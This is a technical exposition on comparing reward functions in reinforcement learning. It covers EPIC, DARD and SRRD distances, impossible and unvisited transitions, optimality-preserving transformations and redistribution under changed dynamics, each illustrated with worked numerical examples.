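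Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, show the effect in a small stock-control problem. A shop can hold at most two units and starts with none. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, and each unit sells for 8. Demand in each of two periods is 0, 1 or 2 units, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and any unit left at the end is worth 1. Ordering two units for an empty shop costs 8, so the period's profit is −8, 0 or 8, depending on demand, and averages 0.

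Replacing each profit with its average changes the chances of reaching a target, even though the policy with the highest expected total stays the same. With the real profits, the best available policy has a 69% chance of a total above 7.5. With the averaged profits, the best chance is 25%, because the shop can no longer earn the 8 from a good first period.

Ma and Yu (2018) turned this into a problem with no final period and a discount of 0.95, and estimated the distribution of returns for one ordering policy. When they used averaged rewards, the estimated probability of a return below a given level differed from simulations by up to 14.5 percentage points. Treating transitions as states, which keeps every individual reward, reduced the largest error to 1.2 points but required a much larger set of states.

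Averaging also gave a narrower distribution in their example, which they explain by the removal of variation among rewards received from the same state. Averaging does remove this variation from the reward at a single step, but it can widen the spread of the whole return. In the two-state environment at k = −0.4, the return has a standard deviation of 0.69. Averaging the reward turns it back into the base reward and raises the standard deviation to 0.83. The spread is smaller under R_−0.4 because landing in x rather than y gives 0.8 less reward immediately but is worth 0.8 more in future reward, and these differences cancel.

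Shaping matters less for a risk-sensitive agent because it shifts the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount, leaving the spread unchanged. For this agent, EPIC correctly distinguishes R_k from the base reward. But the EPIC distance is a poor measure of the change in risk. R_−1 is further from the base reward (0.50) than R_1 is (0.36), even though its standard deviation (0.99) is much closer to the base reward's (0.83) than R_1's is.

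Skalse and colleagues leave open which changes of reward a risk-sensitive agent could ignore. They note that random rewards add a further ambiguity of the same kind, because expected returns depend only on the mean reward for each transition. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models the reward for each state and action as a probability distribution. It uses the full distribution of returns because two policies with the same expected return can carry very different risks.

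Even that much detail would not distinguish R_1 from R_−1, because under both, action a in x gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. The standard deviation of the return is 1.79 under R_1 and 0.99 under R_−1. They differ because R_1 gives the 2 when the agent lands in x, where it can earn more at the next step, while R_−1 gives it when the agent lands in y, where it can't. If the reward were drawn independently of the next state, the standard deviation would be 1.44 for both.

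## Rewards on transitions that never happen

The reward for an impossible transition can take any value without affecting behaviour, and neither shaping nor scaling can remove the difference.

Most of the entries in a reward function may be for transitions that never happen. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent moves one cell at a time. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function for this grid has 40,000 entries, but the agent can make at most 400 transitions. A distance that weights all entries equally therefore mostly compares rewards that no agent will receive.

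### Impossible, unreachable and unvisited

An agent may never receive the reward on a transition because the transition is impossible, because the agent cannot reach the state where it starts, or because the agent could reach that state but doesn't. A variant of the two-state environment contains all three cases. The agent now always starts in x. Action a keeps it where it is, and action b moves it to the other state. The discount is still 0.8, and the reward is 1 for action a in x and 0 otherwise. Every action in a new state, z, leads to x, but no action leads to z.

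Action a can never lead from x to y, so the reward for that transition does not affect any policy's Q-values.

State z is unreachable, so the rewards for leaving it don't affect J, but they do affect the Q-values in z and therefore the best action there. Someone who knows what the agent would do in every state could learn something about these rewards that they couldn't learn by only watching the agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that the trajectories of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and arbitrary changes on transitions the agent cannot reach. These agents take every action some of the time, so they eventually visit every state they can reach.

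An optimal agent may never make some of the possible transitions. In this environment it stays in x forever, receiving a reward of 1 per step for a discounted total of 5, and never visits y. The rewards in y can still vary enormously without changing this behavior, but only if the reward for moving there offsets them. Suppose staying in y gave a reward of 10 per step. Being in y would then be worth 50, or 40 after one step of discounting, so the agent would leave x unless the move to y carried a penalty of more than 35. An observer who sees the agent stay in x can rule out any reward function that makes y this attractive without such a penalty.

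The compensation can also go the other way. If the reward were −10 for staying in y and 0 for moving back to x, the value of y would be 0.8 × 5 = 4. The reward for moving from x to y could then be as high as 1.8, which is more than the reward for staying in x, and staying would still be optimal.

Skalse and colleagues give the general condition. Suppose an optimal agent takes every optimal action with some probability, and an observer sees its trajectories. A reward R' fits these observations exactly when there is a function Ψ on states such that

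E[R'(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a.

Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under R'. In the states the agent visits, the two sides of the condition must be equal for the actions it takes and unequal for the others. In every other state, they must be equal for at least one action, no matter which. The condition places almost no limits on the rewards within unvisited states, but it ties the rewards for entering those states to the best expected return from them.

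### A cycle in which nothing pays

Skalse and colleagues use a three-state cycle in the STARC paper to show how impossible transitions can affect a distance between rewards. Whatever the agent does, it moves from s1 to s2, from s2 to s3 and from s3 back to s1. With two actions, there are 18 combinations of state, action and successor, of which only six are possible. The example compares two rewards that both give 0 for these six. On the 12 impossible transitions, one reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards, so the two are equivalent.

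EPIC removes shaping by subtracting averages over randomly chosen actions and next states, and it puts the two rewards far apart. Two-thirds of the transitions out of any state are impossible and half of those have a reward of 1, so the average reward for leaving any state is 1/3 under uniform distributions. Each canonical form is the original reward minus 1/3, which equals 2/3 on the six impossible transitions with a reward of 1 and −1/3 on the other 12. Over the 18 transitions, the products of the two canonical forms sum to −2 and the squares of each sum to 4. The correlation ρ is therefore −0.5 and the distance is 0.87, larger than the 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards.

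Impossible transitions make up two-thirds of the coverage distribution in this calculation, and they also contribute to the averages that EPIC uses to remove shaping. Restricting coverage to the six possible transitions removes the impossible ones from the distribution but not from the averages. For this pair, the restriction also leaves two constant functions, whose correlation is undefined.

To isolate the second problem, suppose a reward gives 1 for taking the first action in s1 and landing in s2, and 0 for everything else. Compare it with a copy that also gives 3 for staying in s2, which is impossible. The average reward over transitions that start in s2 is 0 under the original and 1 under the copy. With a discount of 0.9, EPIC's shaping removal therefore adds 0.9 more to the copy than to the original on every move into s2, and subtracts 1 more on every move out of it. Even when coverage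 is restricted to possible transitions, where the two rewards are identical, their correlation is 0.68 and their distance is 0.40.

### Removing shaping with the help of the dynamics

EPIC deliberately uses impossible transitions, so it requires a reward function whose values on those transitions are meaningful. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards often don't meet this requirement. A home robot never teleports across a room during training, so the value a learned reward assigns to teleporting is likely to be arbitrary.

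Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the landing places. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')],

where S' is a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S'' is a state it could reach from s' in one step. DARD then calculates the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

In the cycle, this solves the problem with the averages. If (s,a,s') is possible, S' is always s', so all four terms use possible transitions. When coverage is restricted to possible transitions, the pair with an EPIC distance of 0.40 has a DARD distance of 0.

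The last term cancels what the other terms leave behind, but it causes trouble when different actions lead to different states. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds E[γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S')] to the sum of the first three terms. In EPIC this remainder is a harmless constant, but in DARD it depends on s and s', and cancelling it takes a reward for going from S' to S''. That transition may be impossible, because S'' is a successor of s', not of S'.

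Suppose an agent in a corridor steps right from cell 5 to cell 6. From 5 it could have gone left to 4 or right to 6, and from 6 it can go left to 5 or right to 7. Wulfe and colleagues calculate the last term by averaging the rewards for four transitions: left from 4 to 5, right from 4 to 7, left from 6 to 5, and right from 6 to 7. The two that start in 4 are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such transitions are much closer to realistic ones than those EPIC uses.

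DARD also depends on the coverage distribution. For the two rewards that are nonzero only on impossible transitions, uniform coverage of all 18 transitions gives a DARD distance of 0.998, even worse than EPIC's 0.87. Each canonical form is 0.55 on the impossible transitions where the original reward is positive, −0.45 on those where it is zero, and 0 on the possible transitions, so the two forms are almost exact opposites.

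Skalse and colleagues also object that a reward and its DARD canonical form can differ by more than potential shaping, because the last term depends jointly on s and s' and so is not potential shaping. Nobody has shown that the two always rank policies the same way.

DARD does not remove redistribution among possible successors either. In the original two-state environment, every action leads to x or y with equal probability, so DARD's canonical form is the same as EPIC's. The two equivalent rewards are therefore 0.49 apart under both distances.

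### How well DARD works on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers towards a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher it moves the tip of a robot arm to a target. They measured the distance of several rewards from the true reward, then trained a policy on each and scored it by the true reward. The table gives these distances multiplied by 1,000, using coverage from an agent that acts at random.

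| Reward compared with the true one | Bouncing Balls: EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy | Reacher: EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to the shaped reward on real transitions | 690 | 28 | 12.0 | 182 | 50 | 82.3 |
| The same, but fitted on randomly paired states | 14 | 12 | 11.9 | 27 | 31 | 80.4 |
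| Network fitted to preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 64 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. EPIC put the noisy reward far from the true one, even though the two are equivalent in these environments. In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance of 642 equals the distance between the shaped and true rewards before canonicalisation. This makes sense because the noise averages to about zero and so contains no information about the shaping EPIC needs to remove.

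The two networks fitted to the shaped reward led to policies of similar quality, but their EPIC distances from the true reward differed because of their training data. In Bouncing Balls, the distance was about 48 times larger for the network fitted on real transitions. The other network had learned values for the unrealistic transitions that EPIC uses.

In Reacher, EPIC also gave the reward learned from preferences a smaller distance from the true reward than the network fitted on real transitions, although the policy trained on the preference-based reward scored less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 50 and 64 are a poor guide to how different the policies would be.

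Some choices in these experiments favoured DARD. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues gave the networks input features, such as squared distances between s and s', that they expected to produce bad values on unrealistic transitions. In Reacher, they added a reward for reaching the goal and lengthened the time step so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

DARD needs those differences because it compares a transition only with its neighbours. If all the neighbours have nearly the same reward, errors in the learned reward can outweigh the real variation. Wulfe and colleagues found this in Point Maze, where the agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. For a network fitted to the true reward, the distance (again times 1,000) was 195 under DARD and 15 under EPIC. With a time step five times as long, it was 16 under DARD and 6 under EPIC.

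Replacing the known dynamics with a learned model made little difference in most cases. In Reacher with expert coverage, however, the DARD distance of the network fitted on real transitions fell from 184 to 143. The learned model overestimated how far the arm would end up from the target, so DARD sampled fewer transitions near the target's edge, where the reward is hardest to predict.

An error in the model can make DARD miss a real difference between two rewards, but it can never make DARD distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions. If the coverage data contains no collisions either, DARD will treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as equivalent.

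### Mirage and the risk of ignoring rare states

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward, Mirage, to exploit this kind of gap. Mirage matches the true reward of Point Maze except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the real goal. An agent acting at random rarely reaches this spot, and an expert heading for the goal has no reason to go there. The table again gives EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000.

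| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture of both | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 |
| Network fitted to the true reward | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

With expert coverage, Mirage and the true reward itself are both measured at 0.05 from the true reward, and that 0.05 is sampling error. With random coverage, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than the fitted network does, even though a policy trained on Mirage did terribly and one trained on the network did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The problem shows up only with the mixture of expert and random actions, because the expert gets round the wall and the random actions lead away from the goal.

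The mirage is in a part of the maze that the expert could reach but doesn't visit, and nothing on the way there offsets its extra reward. An agent that was optimal under Mirage would go there instead of to the goal, so the expert's behaviour is evidence against Mirage. A distance computed only from the rewards along the expert's path doesn't capture this evidence, because it measures whether the two rewards agree on that path, not whether both would lead an agent to take it.

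Gleave and colleagues' bound on regret still holds for Mirage, but it is too loose to be useful when the coverage distribution comes from expert data. The bound multiplies the distance between the two rewards by a factor that has to be large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that either reward's optimal policy would make. An optimal policy for Mirage spends its time at a spot that almost never appears in the expert data, so the factor is enormous.

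The same factor is a reason to leave out impossible transitions. In the 10 × 10 grid, uniform coverage of all 40,000 triples guarantees a factor of at most 40,000, while uniform coverage of only the 400 possible triples guarantees a factor of at most 400. This is why Gleave and colleagues' recommended coverage leaves out transitions that amount to teleporting. Unreachable states can also be left out, because a state's rewards have no effect on the EPIC distance if neither the state distribution nor the coverage distribution includes that state. Skalse and colleagues also remove unreachable states before comparing rewards.

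### Comparing rewards from incomplete samples

Impossible transitions are easy to leave out of the coverage distribution, but EPIC no longer removes shaping properly if its averages omit them. Nyanhongo and colleagues study this problem, which they call transition sparsity. They assume that rewards are available only for transitions in a sample. Other transitions may be missing because they are impossible or because nobody collected enough data.

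Missing transitions can distort EPIC's estimates, as in a simulated example with eight states, one action and a reward that consists of a constant plus random shaping. The canonical value of every transition should be 0. Over 1,000 simulations with all transitions available, the EPIC estimate for one transition was always 0. With a third of the transitions missing, the estimate's standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. EPIC divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so a missing reward counts as zero and part of the shaping remains.

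Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), draws its averages from sets of states that follow one another in the sample. Let S1 be the successors of s', S2 the non-terminal successors of s, S3 all states in which a sampled transition starts, and S4 the successors of S3. The canonical form begins with

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S1) − R(s,A,S2) − γR(S3,A,S4)].

Shaping would leave behind potentials for all four sets, so SRRD adds four more terms to cancel them:

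E[γ²R(S1,A,S5) − γR(S2,A,S6) + γR(S3,A,S6) − γ²R(S4,A,S5)],

where S5 contains the successors of S1, and S6 those of S2. Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow one another. Some of the transitions they need should still be in the sample, because S3 includes all of S2 and S4 includes all of S1. If every transition is available, the extra terms cancel and SRRD uses the same canonical form as EPIC. Like EPIC and DARD, it therefore leaves redistribution among possible successors in place.

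Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping each method fails to remove, relative to the size of the reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds are weaker evidence for SRRD than they appear, because the proof allows every method to leave up to 2M of shaping in the worst case. The bounds differ because the proof divides 2M by the largest value the canonical reward could take, which is 6Z for SRRD, 3Z for DARD and 2Z for EPIC. This value is largest for SRRD because SRRD adds up more terms. Nyanhongo and colleagues caution that the methods may not perform in this order in practice.

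The experiments are more convincing. They compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself in a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls of the same size. Transitions were sampled separately for the two rewards, and the correct distance was 0. The number of episodes ranged from 1 to 2,000, and each comparison was repeated 200 times. When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC needed. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, the samples contained less than 10% of all triples however many episodes there were. SRRD was clearly the closest to 0 in this case, and EPIC did little better than a comparison with no canonicalisation.

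The distances were also used to identify agents. Given a reward function derived from an unknown agent's behaviour, a classifier found the most similar rewards from known agents and chose the agent that appeared most often among them. The 28 tests covered four kinds of reward in each of seven settings, including grid worlds, the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 tests and than DARD in 24. Its average lead was 3.8 percentage points over EPIC and 3.6 over DARD.

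This is less direct evidence that SRRD measures distance correctly, because a classifier can benefit from any difference that helps tell agents apart, including those that don't affect what the agents do. Comparing the rewards without canonicalisation was, on average, only 2.6 points less accurate than using EPIC.

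## Different rewards with the same best policy

Shaping, scaling and redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies. An optimality-preserving transformation can reorder suboptimal policies, because it only has to keep the same best actions in every state for a given discount and dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues define these transformations with the function Ψ that described an optimal agent's unvisited states, but now the condition on best actions applies in every state. R2 is an optimality-preserving transformation of R1 if some function Ψ on states satisfies

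E[R2(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R1.

Ψ must be the best expected return under R2. Each state has at least one optimal action under R1, so the two sides are equal for at least one action, and Ψ(s) is the largest value the left side takes. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R2, in which the best return from a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted best return from the next state. The equation has only one solution, so Ψ is that solution, and the actions that give equality are the optimal actions under R2. Conversely, if R2 has the same optimal actions as R1, setting Ψ to the best expected return under R2 satisfies the condition.

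### Building a reward with the same best actions

To build such a reward, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state and a penalty c(s,a) for each action, which is zero for the best actions and positive for the others. Then set the expected reward to

r2(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − c(s,a).

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) similarly describes the rewards that make a given policy optimal, using a freely chosen value function and a set of advantages that are never positive. Each advantage is the negative of the corresponding penalty.

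The first two terms of r2 are averaged shaping with the potential −Ψ, and redistribution can vary the individual rewards around r2, so only the penalties are new. The two standards of sameness differ because changing the relative sizes of the nonzero penalties can change the policy ordering but not the best actions, which depend only on which penalties are zero.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not rule out such changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the potential form is necessary only if optimal policies must be preserved whatever the dynamics and reward are. Here both are fixed. The dynamics determine the averages, and the original reward determines which actions may carry a penalty.

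### What an optimal policy reveals

Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. The set of all optimal policies determines the reward to the same extent, because both specify which actions are optimal in each state.

The two-state environment shows why the policy has to use every optimal action. A policy that always takes a is optimal under the base reward, where the two actions tie in y, and also under a reward that pays 1 for a in both states. An observer who sees only this policy can't tell whether b is as good as a in y or worse. If the second reward is the true one and the observer chooses the base reward, an agent optimising the base reward may take b in y and collect 2.5 instead of 5. A policy that sometimes took b in y would have shown the tie.

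Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises with any rule for choosing among optimal policies that sometimes leaves out an optimal action. Such a rule is too ambiguous to identify the set of optimal policies. The observer also has to know that the agent uses every optimal action, because this model of behaviour tolerates no error. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point to the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. This reward fits any demonstration, so a solver that only checks whether the demonstrated policy is optimal may return it.

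The opposite mistake does no harm. If the base reward is the true one and the observer settles on the reward function that rewards a in both states, the agent always takes a, which is also optimal under the base reward. So someone who only wants a good policy doesn't need the two sets of optimal policies to be equal, as long as every policy that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true one. Because a distance is symmetric, it can't show in which direction this condition holds.

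### An even and an uneven reward

The next two rewards each make *a* the only best action in both states. The even reward is 1 for *a* in either state. The uneven reward is 1 for *a* in *x* and 10 for *a* in *y*. Both rewards are 0 for *b*.

For the uneven reward, Ψ(x) = 23 and Ψ(y) = 32. Every action leads to x or y with equal probability, so the average of Ψ at the next step is 27.5, or 22 after discounting. Taking a gives 1 + 22 = 23 in x and 10 + 22 = 32 in y, so the two sides of the condition are equal. Taking b gives 22 in either state, which is less than Ψ in both. The uneven reward is therefore an optimality-preserving transformation of the even one. The penalty for b is 1 in both states under the even reward, but 1 in x and 10 in y under the uneven reward.

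| Policy | Expected return, even reward | Expected return, uneven reward |
|---|---|---|
| a in both states | 5 | 27.5 |
| a only in y | 2.5 | 25 |
| a only in x | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| b in both states | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards have the same best policy and, in this case, the same worst policy. But the two policies in between have equal value under the even reward, while under the uneven reward one has ten times the value of the other.

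EPIC puts the two rewards 0.39 apart. With uniform distributions, the canonical form of the even reward is 0.5 for action a and −0.5 for action b, wherever the agent lands. For the uneven reward, the average reward for leaving a state is 0.5 in x and 5 in y, and the canonical values range from −6.8 to 6.8. Over the eight transitions, the products of the two forms add up to 11 and their squares to 2 and 126.92, so

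ρ = 11 / √(2 × 126.92) = 0.69,

and the distance is √(0.31/2) = 0.39. Little of this comes from redistribution: averaging both canonical forms over the landing states only lowers the distance to 0.34. The rest reflects a real disagreement about how to rank policies.

Rewards with the same best actions can be much further apart. In the pair mentioned earlier, one reward gives 1 for a in x and 0.1 for a in y, and the other swaps these values. Their EPIC distance is 0.72, slightly more than the 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards.

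A Boltzmann-rational agent would behave differently under the even and uneven rewards. With β = 1, it takes a in y 73% of the time under the even reward and more than 99.99% under the uneven one. How often it makes a mistake depends on the size of the penalty, which is why its behaviour determines the policy ordering, while an optimal agent's behaviour usually doesn't.

### Why a linear canonical form cannot remove the difference

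No useful linear canonicalisation can fix this by mapping all rewards with the same best actions to one representative. A canonicalisation is linear if the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms. EPIC's canonicalisation is linear, and Skalse and colleagues require linearity of the canonicalisation in STARC metrics.

If a linear map gives rewards with the same best actions the same canonical form, it must send their differences to zero. The uneven reward minus the even reward is 9 for a in y and 0 elsewhere, so the map must send any reward given only for a in y to zero. A reward of 10 for a in x and 1 for a in y also has the same best actions, so the map must send any reward given only for a in x to zero as well. It therefore sends both the even reward and its negative to zero, which gives them the same canonical form even though b is the best action everywhere under the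 negative.

Shaping and redistribution don't cause this problem because the changes they make form a linear subspace, so adding two such changes, or multiplying one by any number, gives another. Rewards with the same best actions form only a convex cone. Adding the Ψ conditions of two such rewards shows that their sum has the same best actions. Multiplying one by a positive number also keeps the best actions the same, but multiplying by a negative number generally does not.

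Kim and colleagues describe the cone of rewards that make a policy optimal as the normal cone at that policy's occupancy measure, which is the set of rewards for which no other occupancy measure lies further in the reward's direction. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the costs for which a given policy is optimal also form a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

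In the two-state environment, the cones can be drawn in two dimensions. Each reward is a point whose first coordinate is the average reward for action a minus that for action b in state x, and whose second is the same difference in state y. The point's direction from the origin determines the policy ordering, and its quadrant determines the best actions. The even reward is at (1, 1) and the uneven one at (1, 10), both in the upper right quadrant. The base reward is at (1, 0), on the quadrant's border, where the actions tie in y. The four quadrants, four half-axes and origin correspond to the nine possible sets of best actions.

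A nonlinear canonical form could map each of these nine sets to a single point, such as a central reward from the set, but it would then have to be discontinuous at the borders between sets.

### Why no continuous distance can ignore it

The jump also occurs outside canonical forms. A reward is trivial if it ranks all policies equally. If a distance obeys the triangle inequality, varies continuously over pairs of non-trivial rewards, and is zero whenever two rewards have the same best actions, then it is zero between any two non-trivial rewards, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

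In the two-state environment, every reward at (1, ε) with ε > 0 has the same best actions as the even reward at (1, 1), so its distance from the even reward is zero. As ε shrinks to zero, these rewards approach the base reward at (1, 0), so by continuity the base reward is also at distance zero from the even reward. The rewards at (1, −ε) approach the base reward too, and they share their best actions with (1, −1). So (1, −1) is at distance zero from the base reward, and hence from the even one. The same argument at the next border, through (0, −1), shows that the even reward is also at distance zero from (−1, −1), its exact opposite.

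The general proof has three steps.

1. For each deterministic policy, consider all the rewards that make it optimal in every state. Finitely many linear inequalities, which allow ties, define this set, so it is a closed cone. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and every reward has at least one that is optimal, so finitely many closed cones cover the whole space of rewards.
2. The distance between any two non-trivial rewards in one cone is zero. Those for which the policy is the only optimal one all have the same best actions. Any other reward in the cone is a limit of such rewards, because adding a small bonus for the policy's own actions breaks every tie in its favour. Continuity does the rest.
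3. Start with one cone, add every cone that shares a non-trivial reward with it, and continue until there are no more to add. By the triangle inequality, the distance is zero throughout this group. If some cones were left over, the non-trivial rewards would split into two closed sets that don't touch. This is impossible, because the non-trivial rewards form a connected space.

The trivial rewards form a flat subspace with |S|(|A| − 1) fewer dimensions than the whole space. If that number is at least two, the space stays connected when they are removed, because a path can go around them, just as a path in a plane can go around a point. With one state and two actions, the number is one, and removing the trivial rewards cuts the space into two parts. Skalse and Abate found that this is also the only case in which the best actions always determine the policy ordering, so the two standards agree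 there.

The result can apply to distances such as EPIC only if it excludes the trivial rewards. Any useful distance that ignores scale must be discontinuous at the zero reward, because a reward and its negative stay equally far apart as both shrink towards zero.

A distance that jumps elsewhere is possible. The simplest is 0 if two rewards have the same best actions and 1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate note that this construction works for any equivalence relation, but a more informative distance is not always easy to find. The jumps also reflect a real effect, because under perfect optimisation a small change in the learned reward can cause a large loss. Suppose the even reward is the true one and the learned reward gives 1 for a in x and ε for a in y. An agent that is optimal for the learned reward loses nothing if ε is 0.001 and loses half the available return if ε is −0.001. But when a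 learned reward contains some error, a distance with such jumps is unreliable near every tie.

Skalse and colleagues suggest in the STARC paper that a weaker definition of regret might allow more permissive distances. The derivation above shows that a continuous distance cannot ignore every reward difference that preserves the best actions, which limits how permissive it can be.

### Choosing between the ordering and the optimum

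If an agent will be perfectly optimised in this environment, the EPIC distance of 0.39 overstates the disagreement between the even and uneven rewards, because taking action a everywhere is optimal under both. Work on reward shaping often uses this standard of preserving optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes potential-based shaping as the study of extra rewards that are guaranteed to keep the set of optimal policies. The standard is also easy to meet when learning from data, as Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they examine determine enough about the reward to compute an optimal policy.

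But they also point out that learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. Suppose training produces an agent that takes a in only one of the two states. Under the even reward, it doesn't matter which state that is. If the uneven reward is the true one, the agent earns 25 for taking a only in y and 2.5 for taking it only in x.

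The penalties show how close to perfect the optimisation has to be. A policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by

Σ d_π(s,a) c(s,a), summed over all states and actions,

where d_π(s,a) is again the discounted number of times the policy takes a in s. The counts are the same under both rewards, so if R1 and R2 have the same best actions, the shortfall under R2 is at most the shortfall under R1 times the largest ratio of R2's penalties to R1's.

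That ratio is 10 when the agent trains on the even reward and the uneven reward is the true one. A policy that earns 99% of the best return under the even reward falls 0.05 short of it, so it falls at most 0.5 short under the uneven reward and still earns at least 98% of the best return there. At 90% under the even reward, the guarantee drops to 82%, and at 50% it drops to 9%. The disagreement shrinks as training approaches the optimum, at a rate that depends on the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large.

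In training on the uneven reward, a policy that takes action a only in y earns 91% of the best return, so training might look nearly finished even though the agent always makes the wrong choice in x. The same policy earns only 50% under the even reward.

This difference can help an observer who knows roughly how good an imperfect agent is. If an agent takes a only in y and the observer knows that its return is at most 10% below the best possible, the observer can rule out the even reward but not the uneven one. Kim and colleagues use this idea in a learning method that keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its stated limit of suboptimality. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards. With suitable demonstrators, the method can recover rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

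Two rewards that rank policies the same way may still produce different agents if training is imperfect, because the ranking doesn't determine which policy a particular algorithm will reach. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming that results about learning with shaped rewards hold for every learning rule or for nonlinear function approximation, which includes neural networks.

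Skalse and Abate consider how much true reward an agent could lose by moving from any policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. This covers more mistakes than choosing the wrong optimal policy. If the even reward is the learned one and the uneven reward is the true one, the agent could switch from taking a only in y to taking a only in x and lose 82% of the difference between the best and worst returns. With the roles reversed, the largest possible loss is 45%. They prove that any distance between rewards that bounds this loss from both above and below must be zero exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way.

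*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate) treats both standards as useful and adds that, if the purpose of a learned reward is known, equivalence for that purpose is a natural choice. This favours comparing best policies only when someone can compute them. In an environment small enough to solve exactly, checking whether two rewards have the same best policies doesn't require a distance, because one can solve for both and compare the best actions in each state. In larger environments, where this check takes too much computation, perfect optimisation is also hard to guarantee, and the ranking of the other policies matters.

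## When the environment changes

Redistribution and optimality-preserving transformations are harmless only under particular dynamics, so two rewards that differ by either one can have different optimal policies when the environment changes. In the two-state environment, the base reward gives 1 for action a in x. Its redistribution R_2 gives 3 if that action leads back to x and −1 if it leads to y. As long as both outcomes are equally likely, the two rewards give the same ranking of policies.

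Now suppose action a in x always leads to y, and nothing else changes. The base reward still gives 1 for the action, but R_2 always gives −1. An agent that always takes a in x has an expected return of 1.79 under the base reward and −1.79 under R_2, and one that always takes b in x gets 0 under both. Both rewards are 0 for everything except a in x, so R_2 now ranks all policies in the opposite order from the base reward.

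A smaller change can be enough to reverse the order. If action a leads to x with probability q and to y otherwise, R_2 gives an average reward of 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, which is negative when q is below 1/4. A more extreme redistribution, which gives 101 for landing in x and −99 for landing in y, reverses the order when q is below 0.495.

### Redistribution can produce any expected reward

In their paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues prove that the new expected rewards can take any values for state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed. For any reward R1, any training dynamics, any new dynamics and any target L(s,a), some redistribution of R1 under the training dynamics has an expected reward of exactly L(s,a) under the new dynamics for every such pair.

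To see why, fix a state and an action. Let p be the list of training probabilities for the successor states and p' the list of new ones. We need to add some Z to the rewards so that p·Z = 0, which makes Z a redistribution in training, while p'·Z closes the gap between the target and R1's expected reward under p'. Consider the part of p' that is perpendicular to p:

u = p' − [(p·p') / (p·p)] p.

By construction, p·u = 0 and p'·u = u·u, which is positive unless p' is a multiple of p. Both lists add up to 1, so p' is a multiple of p only if the two are equal. If the probabilities have changed, then, some multiple of u closes the gap. In the example, p is (1/2, 1/2) and p' is (0, 1), so u is (−1/2, 1/2). Lowering the expected reward under p' from 1 to −1 requires adding −4u, which adds 2 to the reward for landing in x, subtracts 2 from the reward for landing in y, and gives R_2.

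The theorem matters for any method that learns from data determined by Q-values, such as the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent. Redistribution can't be detected from these data, so there is no guarantee about the expected rewards where the dynamics have changed. Skalse and colleagues give the example of learning a reward in a simulation whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's. They add that if the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

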